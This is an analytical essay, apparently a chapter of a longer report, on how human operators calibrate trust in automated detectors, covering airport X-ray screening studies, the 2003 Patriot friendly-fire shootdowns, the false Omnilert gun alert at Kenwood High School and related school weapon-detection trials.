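Operators could be warned about a system's weaknesses before the first alarm. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such an advance warning with 418 people in Britain, who saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin marks that might be cancerous. The experiment is relevant to public trust in detectors because, unlike most studies of operators, it recruited ordinary people from a wide range of ages and regions.

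All participants received a general introduction to the AI. Some also saw examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones or both. One group that saw both also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of skin could greatly change the AI's answer. For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the assessment and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the difference between these judgements and the AI's actual performance.

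Learning about the limitation had a small and inconsistent effect. It changed ratings of individual cases compared with the group that saw no examples, but did not reliably change general trust in the AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they received beforehand. The five sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated the trust ratings were, and the introductions added about 3%. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. The AI's accuracy differed between the sets, so the gap between ratings and accuracy would differ even if everyone gave the same ratings. The sets explained 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions explained a further 5%.

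Participants' calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. They had little chance to learn because they did not find out which assessments were correct. An airport screener who clears a bag without a search similarly does not find out whether the decision was correct. Feedback after each decision would provide this information.

The experiment measured opinions without asking participants to act on them. Someone who rates an assessment at 70% might still see a doctor, just as someone who doubts a bomb warning might still leave the building.

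### From the laboratory to the control room

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found no field studies. Of the 61 laboratory studies in those papers, 29 explicitly recruited students and only eight recruited experts. Experts may respond differently, and one study in the review found them less willing than lay people to rely on automation.

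The review also questions what many of the studies measured. The most common method is to check whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, but people can do this and still trust both too much. Some researchers calculate how closely trust rises and falls with reliability, but this correlation can also be strong when people trust every system too much. Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal level of reliance. This comes closest to measuring over-reliance and under-trust, if the researchers chose the right ideal. The Michigan experiment shows how easily they can choose the wrong one. It also shows that behaviour does not always reflect trust, because its students preferred looking at photos to doing a dull tracking task.

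With those reservations, Wischnewski and colleagues found that confidence levels, uncertainty displays and updates on reliability often helped, though they sometimes made extra work for users. Explanations had mixed results, and in one study they helped only when the system was unreliable. Several studies suggest that the timing of information matters too. Updating the reliability figure as conditions changed worked better than showing a fixed one, and in another experiment people did best when a cue appeared only after they had begun to rely on the system too much or too little.

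To show such a cue, a system must estimate both its own reliability and the user's trust while the user is working. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that attempts this for hiring, legal and financial tasks. In 15 test sessions, correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between trust and reliability in all six cases in which the chatbot estimated that a user trusted it too much. However, its estimate of its own reliability depended on an observer's judgement of each exchange. A threat detector would have to estimate its reliability without knowing which threats it had missed.

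*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an early field study, describes an AI assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports in a working SOC, leaving the final decision to analysts. Researchers who worked there used it first, until they were comfortable relying on its output to close alerts. They then briefed experienced analysts on its capabilities, limitations and data sources, and offered it to them for the last four months of the study. Every analyst was briefed and could choose whether to use the assistant, so the study cannot show whether knowing its limits changed how much they trusted it.

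## Training screeners and missile crews to work with automation

A briefing can tell operators what to expect from a detector, but training is supposed to let them practise with it and learn from their mistakes. To do that, they need to find out which of their decisions were right, and airport screeners seldom do. After years in the job, a screener may have no direct evidence of how well they or the detector would spot a real bomb.

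### Why people miss what they rarely see

When targets are rare, people also miss a larger share of them, which is called the prevalence effect. In the original experiment, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005, people searched images that resembled X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

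Experts, too, can miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert mammogram readers look for the same cancers in two settings, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. The readers missed 30% of the cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary clinical work, and 12% when they were common. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was too easy.

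*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity (d') did not reliably change, and professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift may be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, but the direction was very consistent. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) reports a similar shift in airport screeners, whose performance did not decline over an hour, with or without breaks.

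Demanding more evidence when threats are rare is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but dangerous if a miss means overlooking a bomb. Telling people after each decision whether they were right can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward demanding more evidence in studies that gave such feedback than in those that gave none. When threats are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

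Training therefore has to show people threats more often as well as give them feedback. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including having people work in pairs and slowing their responses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, but they also increased false alarms.

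### Fictional bombs in real bags

Airports use threat image projection to show screeners more threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works at one European airport. The software picks an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library of about 1,000 and merges it with the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item is fictional. If it is, the screener inspects the bag's image again with the fictional item removed, in case the bag also contains a real threat. If it is not, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosive. The software also reveals any fictional threat the screener missed and records every result. In the European Union, screeners with a low hit rate must have extra training.

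The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, and each screener saw an average of 345 projected threats in half a year, which implies about 12,000 bags per screener. If one bag in 10,000 held a real threat, a screener would encounter about one real threat in that time.

#### Which threats people learn to find

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the same principle with students who searched for rare letters among similar shapes. The researchers mixed extra trials with known targets, called probes, into the task. In one experiment the students looked for a T or an O, and four-fifths of the probes showed the same letter. Their hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, an increase that could be chance. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students looked first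 at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often.

The probes helped even without feedback, so much of the benefit probably came from making targets seem common. False alarms did not increase, but the gain was mostly limited to targets like the ones people had practised on. This is a problem for airports because attackers choose what to hide, and seeing many ordinary guns may do little to prepare a screener for an unfamiliar bomb. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

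Practice seems to improve how well people recognise threats more than how well they search for them. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues tracked people's eye movements over five sessions of looking for knives in X-ray images of bags. The participants became better at recognising knives but did not scan the bags more effectively.

#### How realistic the images are

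Screeners could also learn to spot the projection instead of the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They considered 26% unrealistic for another reason, usually that no terrorist would put the item there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images. The figure was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat into a bag, so airports could avoid most of the problem by using bags for more of the projections.

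The flaws appear to inflate scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners. Threats at an odd angle to the rest of the contents were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

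Better evidence comes from covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 such tests with the same screeners' scores on projected threats. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. On average, screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, which is lower than their hit rate on projected threats. A screener's hit rate on projected threats therefore probably overstates the share of real items they would find.

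The scores are also imprecise. Ranking screeners with a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, took about 100 projected threats per screener. Decisions about individuals call for a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 threats per screener. Because the software at this airport did not record false alarms properly, screeners could also raise their scores just by pressing the button more often.

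#### What projected threats leave out

Threat image projection teaches screeners about their own searching. It can't teach them when to believe an automated aid unless the aid is part of the exercise, and the X-ray machines in Buser's study had no explosives detector. A screener there could be excellent at spotting projected bombs and still dismiss correct explosives alarms, as many did in the Huegli experiments.

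Airports could adapt the method to teach screeners about the detector's mistakes. The software could put a red frame around a harmless object in one bag, leave a projected bomb unframed in another, and then show the screener the right answer. None of these studies tested this. If most of the frames in training were correct, the detector's alarms would seem more reliable than they are at the checkpoint.

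Projection can create a new kind of over-reliance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through projection may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that the suspicious item is not fictional, even though the item might then be real. The researchers recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

### Feedback on decisions made with an aid

Wiczorek and Meyer's product-sorting experiment, in which students used a better aid too little and a worse one too much, also tested whether feedback helps. The better aid was right 90% of the time and the worse one 70%. The students first worked alone, with a d' of about 1.8, which corresponds to about 81% correct.

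All the students received feedback while they practised, including during 80 trials with their aid. In the next 200 trials, only half of them still learned after each decision whether they had been right. The table shows the averages for these 200 trials. Compliance and reliance are measured here by how far the aid's alarm or silence, respectively, moved a student's threshold for rejecting a product.

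| | Better aid, feedback | Better aid, no feedback | Worse aid, feedback | Worse aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' of the aid alone | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| d' of student and aid together | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

With feedback, students using the better aid did nearly as well as the aid would have done alone. Without feedback, they did not do significantly better than they had unaided. Feedback did not help students using the worse aid.

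The researchers expected feedback to work by raising trust in the aid or by lowering students' confidence in themselves. The paper's abstract lists higher trust as a benefit of feedback, but the results show no significant effect on trust, and feedback made students more confident in their decisions. Self-confidence did not predict how much students used the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they give some weight to its advice even when it is poor and want to contribute even when the aid performs better than they do.

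Feedback also made students follow the aid more in general, with no significant difference between the two aids. It may have encouraged them to use whatever aid they had without teaching them how good it was. Following the aid more improved results only when the aid was good enough to rely on.

The students who lost their feedback after practice had 80 trials with it, which were not enough for them to benefit from a better aid over the next 200. Operators at an airport or a missile battery are closer to this group, because neither workplace can supply a correct answer after every decision. Half of the products in the experiment were faulty, so feedback did not teach students to expect no faults.

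### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one by features such as speed, height and direction. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three people in them.

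#### The Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight towards them. They checked for the coded radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence.

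The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry identifies several causes. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about the wider airspace. The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

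Only the last two of these findings concern the crew's training. Better training might have made them wait, but it could not have narrowed the software's criteria, repaired the Tornado's equipment or connected the battery to other units. Their decision is also hard to attribute to over-reliance on the alarm alone, because the missing reply seemed to confirm the alarm. Together, the alarm and the missing reply were weaker evidence than they seemed, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not reply either.

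#### The F/A-18

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, the system was set to fire automatically, but the unit's launchers were on standby. When a missile appeared to be heading towards the unit, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

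The officer's order seemed to be a precaution, but it removed the last barrier to a launch. Training could have made the consequences of that order clearer, and so could a design that required a separate command to fire. A crew also can't judge an alarm properly without knowing whether the system needs their decision before it fires.

#### How rare the real targets were

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and with some 60 Patriot units in the region, units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board pointed out that even a very unlikely error could therefore lead to a shootdown.

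Suppose there were a million such observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile in one of every 100,000. It would raise 10 false alarms alongside nine true ones, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 47%. Acting on such an alarm also risks far more harm than searching a bag. If killing an allied aircrew is as bad as losing the people a missile would hit, the response threshold is 50%, and a crew with no other evidence should not fire. If failing to stop the missile is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and the crew should fire.

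The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That approach was badly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, though it suits a heavy missile attack, when people may not have time to decide on each target. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software and displays as well as training. It also criticised the identification equipment and the poor links between units.

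#### Why a human in the loop was not enough

After the shootdowns, the US Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, to study the crews' role. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argues that approving or supervising launches does not by itself give a person meaningful control. Someone who watches a machine for long, quiet periods and then has seconds to overrule it needs to understand how it classifies objects and when it is likely to be wrong. Without that knowledge, the person mostly confirms the machine's output, and Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

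Army training relied heavily on drills, in which crews rehearsed set responses until they could perform them quickly. Drills teach crews to operate the equipment, but if every alarm in practice is a real threat, crews learn that the right response to an alarm is to fire. Hawley also reports that misclassification problems had appeared in earlier tests and had not been adequately fixed. The Army could therefore have used Patriot's known mistakes to train crews.

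Hawley recommends redesigning the operators' role so that they have real decisions to make, and training them long enough to develop expertise. His argument fits both shootdowns, but it is based on analysing accidents rather than comparing crews with different training. More sceptical crews might also hesitate when a missile is real. To judge the training, the Army would need to measure how often crews fire on friendly aircraft and how often they fail to fire on enemy missiles, using exercises in which the system misclassifies some aircraft and the evidence for some missiles is ambiguous.

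### Practice with a detector's failures

Some experimental evidence supports letting people practise with an aid that makes mistakes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had engineering students use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process control system. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but the training did not completely prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

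The result suggests that operators learn something from experiencing failures that they do not learn from a warning, but it does not show how many failures training should include. Frequent failures would teach operators to doubt a detector that is usually right, and very rare ones might leave them as trusting as before. Trainers could tell operators the real failure rate and explain that the exercise exaggerates it. However, the students in Becker's experiments responded to how often targets appeared even without feedback, so an exaggerated failure rate might affect trust in the same way despite the explanation.

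Research from 2025 and 2026 has not established how long such a benefit lasts. Becker and colleagues measured detection while the probes were still appearing, and none of their participants used an automated aid. At the airport in Buser's study, hit rates on projected threats rose over four years, but screeners may have remembered some of the images, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year. To find out whether practice with failures has a lasting effect, researchers would need to test operators weeks or months after training on failures they had not seen in it.

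## Kenwood High School: armed police and a cancelled gun alert

Some American schools use software that looks for guns in security camera video. Its alerts go mostly to principals and safety staff, who get far less practice with a detector than airport screeners or missile crews. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) covers all 24 school districts in the state. Four used this software and six more were considering it. Training on weapon detectors of any type lasted between an hour and a day.

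Baltimore County has used Gun Detect, an automated threat detection system made by the Virginia company Omnilert, since 2023. On 20 October 2025 the system raised a false alarm about a student outside Kenwood High School. School safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed four teenagers.

### From the camera to the police

When Omnilert (2023) announced the contract, it promised "near-instant response at the first sight of a gun" from 7,000 cameras. By spring 2024 the software covered all 165 of the county's schools.

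Several people are supposed to look at an image before the police hear about it. The software searches for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that anything above a set threshold goes to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who decide whether to forward it to the district. Safety professionals in the district's Department of School Safety then validate or cancel the alert. The department notifies the police of validated alerts, and nobody should take further action on cancelled ones. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

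Such checks suit a detector with many false alarms, because looking at an image harms nobody, while sending armed officers to a group of teenagers is dangerous.

The district's update also gives the official timeline for the evening.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
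| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, called the precinct because the alert had come after school hours. The alert had been cancelled 11 minutes before the call and 17 minutes before the first patrol car arrived.

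The teenagers were football players waiting for a ride home after practice. Body camera footage shows officers approaching the teenagers with guns drawn and then handcuffing them, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). The officers found no gun. Taki Allen, the student in the image, remembered wondering whether the officers were going to kill him.

Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. One member of the police department had helped cancel it at 7:06, and another passed it on as a live threat at 7:17. Officers responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which mentions neither the software nor the cancellation. The students say an officer explained after the search that "it's the Omnilert", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026),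 which summarises a Guardian article about their lawsuit. If so, at least one officer knew the source by then, but this doesn't show what the officers knew when they drew their guns.

### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints, and sent its findings to the district in November 2025. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, describes them in detail.

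Investigators concluded that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag of Doritos alone. His hand held an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers" near hip or pocket level. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. These explanations are compatible, since a shiny object may look like a gun only when someone holds it in a certain way. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

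The inspector general also found a weakness in how staff learned of cancellations. The principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert.

The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. Staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts, and nobody had received individual training.

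#### The finding of no bias

Some of the complaints alleged that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. All four teenagers are Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects and does not factor in race or gender.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejected this conclusion. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he predicted that a Black person walking a dog on school property would set off a false alarm and a white woman would not. He also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white.

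Software that does not use race can still raise more false alarms about one group than another, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish from darker skin in poorly lit footage. Ruling this out would require comparing false alarm rates across groups of students, and neither The Banner nor WMAR mentions such a comparison. Davis's question about the principal concerns a human decision, so findings about the software cannot answer it.

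### What the percentages measure

According to Matthews, the inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same period, the district received alerts for 4% of flagged objects, and fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required police notification.

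In their lawsuit, the students cite the inspector general for the claim that more than 99% of alerts in the county were false positives. This figure covers only alerts and leaves out every phone, bottle and bag that the cameras recorded without raising one, so it doesn't show that the software is wrong 99% of the time when it judges whether something is a gun.

Staff received thousands of alerts over the two years, and the inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If there were 5,000 alerts, and these were the 4% that passed Omnilert's filter, the software had flagged about 125,000 objects. That is roughly 170 a day, or one per camera every eight weeks. Thousands of harmless objects pass a school corridor camera in that time, so the false alarm rate per object could be tiny even though almost every alert was false. Most alerts were false because the base rate of guns is low, as it is for bombs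 at airports.

The 1% figure is also not exactly a positive predictive value (PPV), because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica can be useful even if it doesn't require the police, just as a security analyst may dismiss a correct alert about software the company has approved. The figure doesn't measure the hit rate either, because it leaves out any guns the software failed to flag.

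#### The alleged 90% score

The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that the object in this alert was a gun. Anyone who took that number literally would think an armed response was justified, even if they considered a wrongful armed stop as bad as a missed gun.

The inspector general's figures suggest that a score of 90% should not be taken literally. If fewer than 1% of the district's alerts showed a real gun, at most about 1.1% of them could have had an accurate score of 90%, because 90% of 1.1% is about 1%. Either such scores are extremely rare or they do not mean a 90% chance of a gun. Replicas complicate the calculation, since the software might reasonably score a realistic toy as a gun. The scores could be too high if developers calibrated the software on images in which guns were far more common than in schools.

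It is unclear whether the score influenced anyone at Kenwood. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) states that the system reported a 90% probability to the school, but it does not say that the principal read the number or acted on it. In laboratory experiments, people have often given such scores little weight.

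### What the principal trusted

The principal's call looks like over-reliance on the detector, since very few alerts had ever required the police. But the principal also watched the video and enlarged the image before calling. Seeing a hand holding something at hip level could reasonably have increased their suspicion.

However, the image was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The software had flagged it because something in it resembled a gun, so the principal was likely to see a resemblance whether or not a gun was there. Three people whose duties included reviewing these alerts had already examined and rejected this one. The principal had less experience reviewing alerts and was viewing the image on a phone.

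The cancellation matters more than the software or the image. The principal, as they told investigators, noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. On this account, the principal believed the alert was still active because they had seen no message to the contrary, so they were trusting the procedure for reporting mistakes rather than the detector.

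Knowing about the cancellation should have changed the decision. Suppose the principal thought, after seeing the image, that there was a 10% chance of a gun, and that reviewers cancel 99% of harmless alerts and mistakenly cancel 5% of real ones. A cancellation then reduces the chance of a gun to about 0.6%. Telling an officer is easy to defend at 10%, but at 0.6%, with no sign of danger except an image that others had already checked, the principal should have asked the safety office why it had cancelled the alert.

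The principal arguably also trusted the procedure too little by going to the school resource officer, because the procedure left the decision about calling the police to the safety office. The official timeline does not show when the principal tried to contact safety staff. If the principal tried before 7:17 and nobody answered, the officer was an understandable substitute. If the principal tried only afterwards, he or she bypassed the people whose job was to decide.

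The evidence, which comes partly from the principal's account, fits a missed cancellation better than excessive trust in the software. The officers who drew their guns were acting on a report from a colleague, who had heard it from the principal. Each person who passed it on made it seem more credible without adding new evidence.

### Retraining and the lawsuit

School officials initially said that Omnilert had worked as intended. The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that the company called the alert a "false positive" but maintained that the system had responded as designed. This is a fair description of the first two minutes, when the software flagged a doubtful object and people correctly rejected it. It is less convincing if the system is also meant to ensure that everyone who receives an alert learns of its cancellation.

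Community members and lawmakers, including county councilman Julian Jones, asked for a review. On 28 October, Jones, the district and the police department issued a joint statement. They promised annual retraining, and the police said they would remind school resource officers of the after-hours procedures. Jones said the agencies had shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the statement describes none of them.

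The inspector general recommended training executive staff and police twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said that the report's findings affirmed its own account and that it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators in November.

Training can make clear to a principal who is allowed to call the police, but it does little about a message hidden behind an enlarged photograph. Showing an alert's current status alongside the image in the app might help. The district could also test for this problem in its scenario-based training by cancelling a practice alert while staff are still examining it and seeing who notices.

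On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law brought the case on their behalf and summarises it in *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, some of which go further than the official findings.

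| Subject | Official account or finding | Students' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the alert | The hand's movement, position and angle | The software mistook a bag of chips for a gun, with a 90% probability |
| Omnilert's reviewers | They filter out most flagged objects | They missed the error and forwarded the alert |
| The principal | Overlooked the cancellation while viewing the alert | Sent a screenshot to the officer without checking that the alert was active |
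| Procedures | Only the safety office should notify police, but cancelled alerts could still reach them | School officials failed to put adequate procedures in place |
| Police conduct | The first officer responded to a report of a person with a weapon | Officers stopped and searched the students unlawfully |

The complaint accuses officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district did have a written division of responsibilities, which it published eight days after the incident. The stronger criticism is that this division failed when someone outside the safety office acted on an alert, and that the district cannot prove it trained people to follow those responsibilities.

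The students want damages and a court order to stop the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The district declined to comment on the case. Omnilert apologised to the students and said what happened to them should not have happened, but defended its approach, arguing that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome".

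That argument justifies showing doubtful images to a trained reviewer, but not an armed response to an image that reviewers have rejected. An armed response can itself end in a student's death, and the students bore that risk rather than the staff who passed on the alert.

### Rules for cancelling an alert

The Maryland Center for School Safety notes that districts with camera software have several people receive and follow up on each alert, so that no alert depends on one person. Extra recipients make it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun, but each of them could also miss a cancellation. If each recipient independently had a 5% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one did would be 54% with 15 recipients and 14% with three.

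A district can address both risks by letting many people see an alert but requiring anyone who wants to send it to the police to check its status with the safety office first. Baltimore County's rules already left the decision to that office. However, nothing physically prevented the principal from taking a screenshot, which does not update when someone cancels the alert.

The inspector general found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR. A second safeguard therefore has to be on the police side. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Either measure might have stopped the response at Kenwood even after the principal's mistake. But neither would work unless the caller told the precinct that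 the report came from Omnilert, because a dispatcher who hears only of "a suspicious person with a weapon" has no reason to look for a cancelled alert.

For the same reason, the organisation wants dispatchers to tell responding officers when a call began with an AI alert. Officers would then know that nobody at the scene may have seen a gun. They might still approach carefully, but they would have more reason to look at the students' hands before ordering them to their knees.

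The proposal to require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation carries more risk. Reviewers see the same limited image as everyone else and will sometimes be wrong. A teacher who sees a student holding a gun should be able to call the police immediately, even if the alert has been cancelled. The rule would be safer if it applied only to people whose sole evidence is the image the reviewers rejected. Dispatchers also need a rule for when the safety office does not answer. They could send officers but describe the report as unconfirmed, which would avoid delay without presenting an old screenshot as a sighting.

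### The alleged miss at Antioch High School

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged failure to detect a gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding other students before killing himself. The school had Omnilert's gun detection software, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that Antonyous Henin, who survived with a graze, sued Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed and maintained the system.

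Henin filed the suit in May 2026. It alleges that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit what the software can detect. No court has established these allegations.

If the software did miss a gun, as alleged, the reason matters. It can't detect a gun that is under a coat or outside a camera's view, however low its alarm threshold is set. If the gun was visible but small or badly lit, a lower threshold might have caught it, but would also have caused more false alarms like the one at Kenwood. Omnilert's argument that false alarms are necessary to avoid missing guns is therefore persuasive only for guns that are visible but hard to detect.

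Estimating a hit rate would require knowing how many visible guns the cameras had recorded and how many of those the software had flagged, so one missed gun is not enough. The alleged failure to disclose limits is more directly relevant to trust, because staff who expect the cameras to find any gun may take the absence of an alert as proof that there is none, and might then see less need for searches at the door. There is no evidence yet that staff at Antioch did so.

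### The Hempfield trial

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a different kind of detector and decided not to rely on it. It was one of several schools that agreed to help train Wi-AI, a system from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the path of Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. The system needs no cameras and could in principle find hidden guns that Omnilert's software cannot detect.

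Wi-AI had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made it the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station. The school switched the system off, and the district will get its money back because the programme never launched full-time.

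CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said Hempfield was a testing site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. The results reflect poorly on the product, but the trial was a good way to introduce a detector because the school learned how often it was wrong before depending on it. Baltimore County, by contrast, connected Omnilert to every school within about a year, and the weakness in its cancellation messages became public only after police had pointed guns at students.

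Even the 95% target would have been too low for a main security system unless staff could check alarms quickly. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of unarmed students, a school with 1,000 students would have about 50 false alarms every morning.

Hempfield has kept its walk-through detectors, which also produce false alarms. But when one sounds, a staff member standing next to the student can look in the bag. At Kenwood, nobody from the safety office was with the student, and the first people to check in person what he was holding were armed police officers.

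## Live facial recognition by British police

British police use live facial recognition to look for wanted or missing people in crowds. Officers usually wait near the cameras and can stop someone within moments, whereas at Kenwood the people reviewing the alert were far from the student. The officers can often discover a mistake on the spot, but only by questioning someone who was just walking down the street.

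### From a passing face to a police stop

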